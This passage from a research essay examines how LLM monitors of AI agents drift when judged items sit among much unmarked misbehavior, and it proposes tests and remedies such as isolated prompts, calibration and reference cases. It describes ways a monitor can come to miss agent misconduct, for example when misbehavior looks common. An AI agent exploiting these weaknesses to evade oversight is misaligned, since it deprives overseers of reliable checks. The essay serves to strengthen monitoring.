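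The models that were generally strictest about rules shifted about as much as the least strict. But every change gave the models a reason to break the rule, and some of those reasons may be good. The models were also choosing their own actions rather than judging another agent's. Sauter and Schirmer didn't vary how common rule-breaking was or whether anyone approved of it, and none of the other experiments measured whether models infer that a behavior is allowed because it is common and nobody comments on it.

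Sometimes the monitor is right to infer that a practice is allowed. If the operator, the company that deploys the agents and sets their rules, has authorized copying records to the folder, the copying is no violation and the monitor should stop flagging it. But authorization covers only the practice it names, and it has to come from someone entitled to give it. A user's thanks or an agent's remark that the team always works this way doesn't authorize the practice, though it may be a reason to check whether the operator has.

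## How to test a monitor for this effect and how to limit it

No published experiment appears to have measured how a monitor's verdict on a fixed item changes with the share of unmarked misbehavior around it. The closest is *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025), which used hostile sentences instead of agent misconduct.

### The closest existing experiment

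Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed hateful, offensive or toxic sentences with harmless ones, numbered them, and asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They tested several fixed prompt lengths, with harmful sentences making up 5, 10, 25 or 50% of the prompt, and drew 128 random prompts for each setting.

As harmful sentences became more common, the models caught a larger share of them. A higher base rate doesn't raise that share by itself, and the sentences came from the same pool at every base rate, so the models' behavior must have changed. Masking or contrast would have lowered the share. A learned base rate explains the increase better, and so does copying, since a model that has just listed several numbers may be more likely to list another.

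However, the models caught fewer harmful sentences in these long prompts than when they read the same sentences one at a time. Reading many items together apparently made them flag less, and a higher share of bad items partly reversed this. The same could be true of Gemma-4, which flagged fewer comments in Xie and Alanwar's batches than when it read them individually.

According to the paper's abstract, performance peaks when 25% of the prompt is harmful. Performance here means macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser attribute the later decline to models leaning toward "harmful" and misjudging more harmless sentences. But a monitor that never changes can produce the same peak. If it always flags 50% of harmful sentences and 10% of harmless ones, its macro-F1 is 0.61 when 5% of sentences are harmful, 0.71 at 25% and 0.69 at 50%. The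 paper doesn't give false alarm rates, so it is unclear whether the models became more willing to flag sentences in general or better at finding harmful ones. It also doesn't test prompts in which most sentences are harmful.

### A test that would separate the views

A better test would show the monitor the same items in contexts that differ only in how much misbehavior they contain and how it is presented. Each context could hold twenty other cases, of which 0, 2, 10 or 18 are bad. The bad cases would appear without comment, with a correct flag, or with a remark that they are acceptable. When the context contains verdicts, the good cases should have them too, so the condition with no bad cases requires one version with verdicts and one without. That makes eleven contexts, and adding one of neutral filler of the same length and an empty one makes thirteen.

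*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar layout, but to test whether the model's own disposition changes. It places 100 earlier medical exchanges before each question, with 0, 75, 90 or 100% of the answers in those exchanges harmful.

The test items should include clear and borderline cases of both good and bad behavior. Some cases should be borderline because a fact is in doubt, and others because it is unclear how serious the act is. The experimenter should analyze these two kinds separately, so that the effects of a learned base rate and of contrast don't cancel each other out.

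Borderline cases are hard to label. When five outside raters sorted Temkit's items into clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous, all five agreed on only 41% of them. If people can't agree whether an act is bad, a flag on it can't be scored as a hit or a false alarm, so the experimenter can only report how often the monitor flags such acts in each context.

The order of the surrounding cases matters too, because Li and Ding found that a verdict can depend on the last three. An experimenter could take contexts with 2, 10 and 18 bad cases and end some of each with a bad case, a good one and another bad one. If verdicts still differed between these contexts, the last three cases couldn't be the reason.

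The table gives each view's prediction for the criterion, c, as the share of bad cases rises. A higher c means fewer flags.

| View | Bad cases unmarked | Bad cases flagged | Bad cases approved | Where the change is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated baseline | Rises | Rises less, if the monitor excludes flagged cases from what it considers normal | Rises | Between 0 and 10% |
| Contrast | Rises | Rises equally | Rises equally | In proportion to the share if rank matters, or at the first very bad act if range does |
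| Learned base rate | Falls, if the monitor recognizes the bad cases | Falls most | Changes little | Between 0 and 10% |
| Copied labels | No change | Falls | No change, because every case is labeled acceptable at every share | Roughly in proportion to the share |
| Inferred permission | Rises | No change | Rises | Once the act looks common |
| Fixed standard | No change | No change | No change | Nowhere |

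A monitor that avoids repeating its own verdicts would flag less after a run of flags, but not after misbehavior shown without verdicts. Testing with blatant misbehavior helps separate a contaminated baseline, where the monitor treats the bad behavior in its context as normal, from contrast, where an act seems milder next to worse ones. Only a contaminated baseline should make the monitor miss blatant acts.

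Discrimination, d', need not change under any of these views. But it could fall if the new item resembles bad ones the monitor has come to treat as normal, or rise if the monitor has learned from earlier cases to recognize a particular trick. The experimenter should therefore report d' and c together, separately for clear and borderline items. When a monitor flags all or none of the items in a group, the formulas give infinite values. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items in every group before calculating the rates.

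For a monitor with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, one verdict on each of 200 good and 200 bad items gives a standard error of about 0.08 for c and 0.15 for d'. Repeated verdicts reduce the noise in each item's result, but they can't replace a varied set of items.

Some repetition is still necessary, because small changes in a prompt can alter verdicts. In Xie and Alanwar's harm and grading tasks, running identical prompts one at a time instead of in parallel changed 0.5 to 2.1% of decisions. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed up to 8.4%. Using five wordings and eight samples per wording for each of the 400 items in all thirteen contexts would require 208,000 verdicts per monitor. One sample per wording would reduce that to 26,000.

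### Why every context needs the same length

Monitors lose accuracy in long transcripts, whatever the transcripts contain. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models miss more harmful sentences as prompts get longer. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that in long contexts, standard monitors can rate harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones. If the contexts with more bad behavior are also longer, testers could mistake the effect of length for a monitor becoming more tolerant or more suspicious.

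Matching the length of the contexts isn't enough, because the surrounding cases also give the monitor something to judge. Temkit tested the effect of earlier judgments by replacing fifty of them, half "yes" and half "no", with fifty factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. On the code items, GPT-4.1 Nano's average bias score went from −0.30 to −0.05, a difference from zero that could be due to chance. Llama 3.2 3B's went from −0.45 to −0.18. Most of the shift therefore came from the earlier judgments, but some of Llama's appeared even when the earlier conversation contained no judgments. A difference between an empty context and one full of misbehavior could thus come from the context's length, the presence of other cases, or the badness of those cases. Adding the filler context and the context with only good cases to the comparison separates these causes.

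A test should also use contexts of more than one length, with every context matched at each length. Temkit's average shift was about the same after 5 turns as after 50, but Llama's probability of answering "yes" kept rising from 5 turns to 50, by 0.04 after mostly "no" histories and by 0.13 after mostly "yes" ones.

### One item per prompt

The simplest remedy is to have the monitor judge each item in a new context, so that unrelated cases can't affect its verdict. Temkit recommends this for decisions where a mistake would be serious, and Xie and Alanwar recommend it for ambiguous items.

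The drawback of separate requests is the cost of repeating the instructions. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each of 25 items takes 500, separate requests use 62,500 tokens and a single batch uses 14,500. Many services offer prefix caching, which stores the processed instructions for reuse and provides much of the saving without batching. If the service charged a tenth of the normal price for the stored part, the separate requests would cost the same as 19,300 tokens at the normal price.

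Cost is a good reason to batch short comments but a poor one to batch agent transcripts, which are so much longer than the instructions that sharing the instructions saves little. With 50,000 tokens per transcript, putting 25 in one prompt would save less than 4%, even without caching.

Some users might prefer to keep their batches and take a majority vote over several orders of each one. Reordering can't remove the effect of which items are in a batch, however. Xie and Alanwar tested this method on harm and grading. They put the same items into two different sets of random batches and counted how many decisions differed between the two. With a majority vote over three orders of each batch, 71 to 76% of those differences remained. With nine orders, which requires running each batch nine times, 52 to 60% remained.

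Voting over different batches also varies an item's neighbors, but the majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the model's verdict on the item alone in 8.4 to 17.8% of decisions. If most of the available items are bad, nearly every random batch will be mostly bad too, so voting would preserve any shift this causes.

A fresh context is harder to arrange when the monitor judges one agent's long transcript. If the monitor reads only step 40, it misses evidence that the agent lied at step 3. Judging steps separately may still work for acts that are clearly forbidden whatever came before them, such as disabling a security check.

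If there isn't enough money to send every item in a separate request, Temkit suggests doing so only for uncertain items, because their judgments shift the most. The probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers can identify many of these items. Probabilities taken from a batch could miss some, because the batch may have already pushed them close to 0 or 1, so it is safer to use probabilities from a first pass without other cases in the context.

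### Mixing good and bad items

Temkit also recommends alternating items likely to get a "yes" with those likely to get a "no". In the supporting experiment, three small models each judged 21 items in one conversation, with their own earlier answers still in the context. The items came either in blocks (clearly good, then borderline, then clearly bad) or with the different kinds alternating.

With the sorted order, the share of "no" answers rose from 0.07 near the start to 1.0 by position 14. The clearly bad items begin at position 14, so a judge with a fixed standard would show almost the same rise. The main text of the paper describes the rise as the judge becoming stricter as it goes along, but Temkit acknowledges in an appendix that the design can't separate the two explanations.

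The experiment also gives no direct evidence that alternating keeps verdicts closer to those a model gives in clean conversations, where it judges each item alone. The average bias score was −0.116 for the alternating order and −0.015 for the sorted order, which is close enough to zero to be chance. The sorted average might, however, hide shifts in opposite directions at the start and end.

In a mostly bad batch, there may also be too few good items to alternate with. If 18 of 20 items are bad, someone has to add 16 good ones to make the mix even, which means 80% more reading. An even mix may not help much, since Temkit's evenly split histories shifted verdicts almost as much as the mostly "no" ones. Mixing at least prevents the worst arrangement, in which every borderline item follows a long run of bad ones.

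### Balanced orders and a statistical correction

A more careful way to order items is a Williams square, which Li and Ding tested for AI judges. The judge reads the same items in several batches, arranged so that each item appears once in every position and comes directly after every other item exactly once. For four items, the square is:

| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
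| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this square, C comes directly after A, B and D once each. Thirty items need thirty batches, so each item gets thirty verdicts.

In simulations of choosing the best of six items, the square helped only when the judge treated the first position very differently from the others. With settings based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge picked the right item 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often with the square than with random orders. The square gave no detectable gain with settings based on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

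The other option is to keep random orders and correct the verdicts afterwards. Li and Ding do this by fitting the model of serial contrast described earlier and comparing its estimates of each item's quality, θ, instead of the raw verdicts. The correction matters most when comparing groups. When they simulated two groups with the same average θ but different spreads, a test on the raw acceptance rates wrongly found a difference in 18% of simulations with 30 batches and 55% with 150. A standard test using the fitted model did so in about 4 to 6%.

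The plain rates mislead because the relationship between log-odds and probability is curved. Suppose every act by one agent has log-odds of −0.5 of being flagged, a 38% chance. Another agent has the same average log-odds, but half its acts are at −2.5 and half at 1.5. Those acts are flagged 8% and 82% of the time, or 45% on average. More data would only strengthen the evidence that the two agents differ. A safety team may not want the correction here, since the second agent's higher flag rate reflects the fact that half its acts look seriously bad.

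Neither method restores the monitor's ordinary standard in a mostly bad batch. If 27 of 30 items are bad, every item has mostly bad neighbors in any order. The square makes the comparison between items fairer but doesn't remove a shift common to all of them. The fitted model can't detect such a shift, because lowering every item's θ by the same amount is indistinguishable from a change in the judge's standard. Estimating the shift would require judging the same items in batches with different shares of bad behavior.

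### Contextual and batch calibration

Calibration corrects a model's leaning toward one answer by changing its probabilities after it has read the item. Contextual calibration, the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures the leaning with the "N/A" input described earlier, then divides each answer's probability by the probability it had for that empty input:

corrected score for an answer = probability for the real item / probability for the empty input

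In their film review example, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. If it gave a real review a 60% probability of being positive, the corrected scores would be 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the answer would become "negative". The correction moves the cutoff for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

Adjusting a monitor's verdicts by the probability of "misbehavior" it gives for an empty input could cancel a tendency to copy earlier verdicts. It would also remove what the monitor correctly learned about how common misbehavior is, because that knowledge and the copying tendency both raise this probability. Contrast effects are harder to correct because they depend on how an act compares with the others, and an empty input contains no act.

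An empty input may not be neutral either. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that a model asked whether one text followed from another judged that "N/A" followed from "N/A". Similarly, a monitor may judge from an empty transcript that the agent did nothing wrong. Tan and colleagues applied contextual calibration separately to every item, which took three model calls per item and lowered accuracy in 10 of 16 combinations of model and task.

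Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues proposed instead, uses real items. It averages each answer's probability over a batch and subtracts that average:

corrected score for an answer = probability for this item − average probability over the batch

Batch calibration needs no extra model calls, and on thirteen language tasks it raised average accuracy from 66% to 74% for a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and from 75% to 81% for a large one. But it assumes that a high average score reflects the model's bias. If the average is high because most of the batch really is bad, batch calibration can cause the monitor to miss bad behavior because it is common.

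Suppose a monitor judges twenty items. It gives twelve bad ones a 95% probability of misbehavior, six bad ones 80%, and two good ones 40%. The average is 85%. An uncorrected monitor with a cutoff of 50% gets every verdict right. After batch calibration, an item at 80% scores

misbehavior: 0.80 − 0.85 = −0.05

no misbehavior: 0.20 − 0.15 = +0.05

and the monitor passes it. The miss rate rises from zero to a third, and there were no false alarms to remove in exchange. The same thing happens in reverse when misbehavior is rare. In a batch with an average of 15%, the monitor would flag an item at 20%.

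This is another case of the contaminated baseline, because the cutoff rises with the share of bad items even if the language model's probabilities don't change.

Zhou and colleagues' main experiments didn't vary how common each answer was within a batch. On MRPC, a set of sentence pairs of which about two thirds are paraphrases, batch calibration lowered accuracy for the large PaLM 2 and for both models that Tan and colleagues tested, though it helped the small PaLM 2. The imbalance may partly explain the drops, but the evidence is weak.

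A milder version subtracts only a fraction γ of the average. With two possible answers, the cutoff is then

cutoff = 0.5 + γ × (average − 0.5)

In the example, the cutoff is 85% with γ = 1 and 67.5% with γ = 0.5. At the lower cutoff, the monitor again flags all eighteen bad items. Zhou and colleagues choose γ using labeled data, which would have to contain about as much misbehavior as the batches the monitor will judge. A safer approach is to calculate the average once, on a reference batch with a known mix of good and bad items, and never update it from live traffic. This keeps the cutoff fixed, but it wouldn't correct bias from the live context.

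### A written standard and fixed reference cases

If a monitor's instructions define what counts as bad behavior, it has less need to infer a standard from the surrounding cases. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) shows that a specific description can matter a lot when judges look for hidden intentions in a model's output. When the judges weren't told which category to look for, the miss rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 22% to 52%, and the false alarm rate of Claude Opus 4 rose from 15% to 66%. The study didn't vary how much misbehavior surrounded each item, so it supports giving clear instructions in general but doesn't show that they reduce context effects.

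Even a clear rule can leave open how serious a violation is. To clarify this, an engineer can include reference cases, the same set of labeled examples, in every prompt. For example, one might have a severity of 3 and another a severity of 7. No experiment seems to have tested whether such examples keep a monitor's standard steady when the behavior in the rest of the context gets worse.

Range-frequency theory suggests that reference cases would help only partly. In the example from the section on contrast, an act with a severity of 5 received a judgment of 0.65 among mostly mild acts and 0.35 among mostly severe ones. Adding eight reference cases, with severities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, changes the judgments to 0.58 and 0.42. The gap shrinks by nearly half, but a monitor with a cutoff of 0.5 would still flag the act in the first context and pass it in the second. More reference cases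 would shrink the gap further but lengthen the prompt.

Labeled examples can also introduce a bias of their own. In AutoMonitor-Bench, adding a few lowered the criterion for two monitors and raised it for two others. Anyone who adds examples should remeasure the monitor's error rates afterwards.

Known cases can also be used to measure drift, if the monitor isn't given the answers. A team can place good and bad cases among the real items and measure hits and false alarms directly. Temkit advises watching the ratio of accepted to rejected items, but that ratio also changes when agents behave better or worse. With 100 good and 100 bad cases, the standard error of c would be about 0.11 for the monitor described earlier, low enough to detect a shift of half a standard deviation but not a small shift. The test cases have to appear in the same contexts as the real items, because a monitor that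 passes a test in a clean prompt may still drift in use.

### When the monitor should see items together

Some misconduct shows up only when a monitor compares transcripts. Two agents may both bill a client for the same work, or one agent may give two customers contradictory accounts of the same event. Each transcript can look innocent alone, so a monitor that reads each one in a fresh context would miss the problem.

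Comparing items can also help a model rank them. For the four larger models that Xie and Alanwar tested, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, batching raised the AUROC on the harm task by 0.011 to 0.057. These models gave many comments the same grade when reading them one at a time, but spread the grades out more in a batch. On the grading task, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.021 to a gain of 0.035. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that another kind of batching, grading one answer on several criteria in a single call, lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings.

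Showing items together makes sense when the question is how they relate, or when someone needs to rank cases for human review. It makes less sense when each item needs a yes-or-no verdict under a rule. A monitor could do both in two passes. It would first judge each transcript alone under a written policy, then read related transcripts together to look for contradictions, repeated tricks or signs of coordination. If the second pass could add flags but not remove any, seeing widespread misbehavior couldn't lead the monitor to drop a flag it had already raised. There would be more false alarms, however, because the second pass couldn't correct mistaken flags from the first.

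A monitor also has to consider many steps together when it judges one agent's long transcript. *Paranoid Monitors* proposes that a model first extract the facts into a ledger and then judge the ledger instead of the transcript. In long contexts, this widened the average gap between the suspicion scores of malicious and harmless runs from about zero to more than 1.5 points. However, a ledger that lists thirty-nine violations still fills the context with misbehavior. To limit contrast, the judging step could receive only the facts relevant to the act it is judging, such as what the agent knew and what its instructions allowed.
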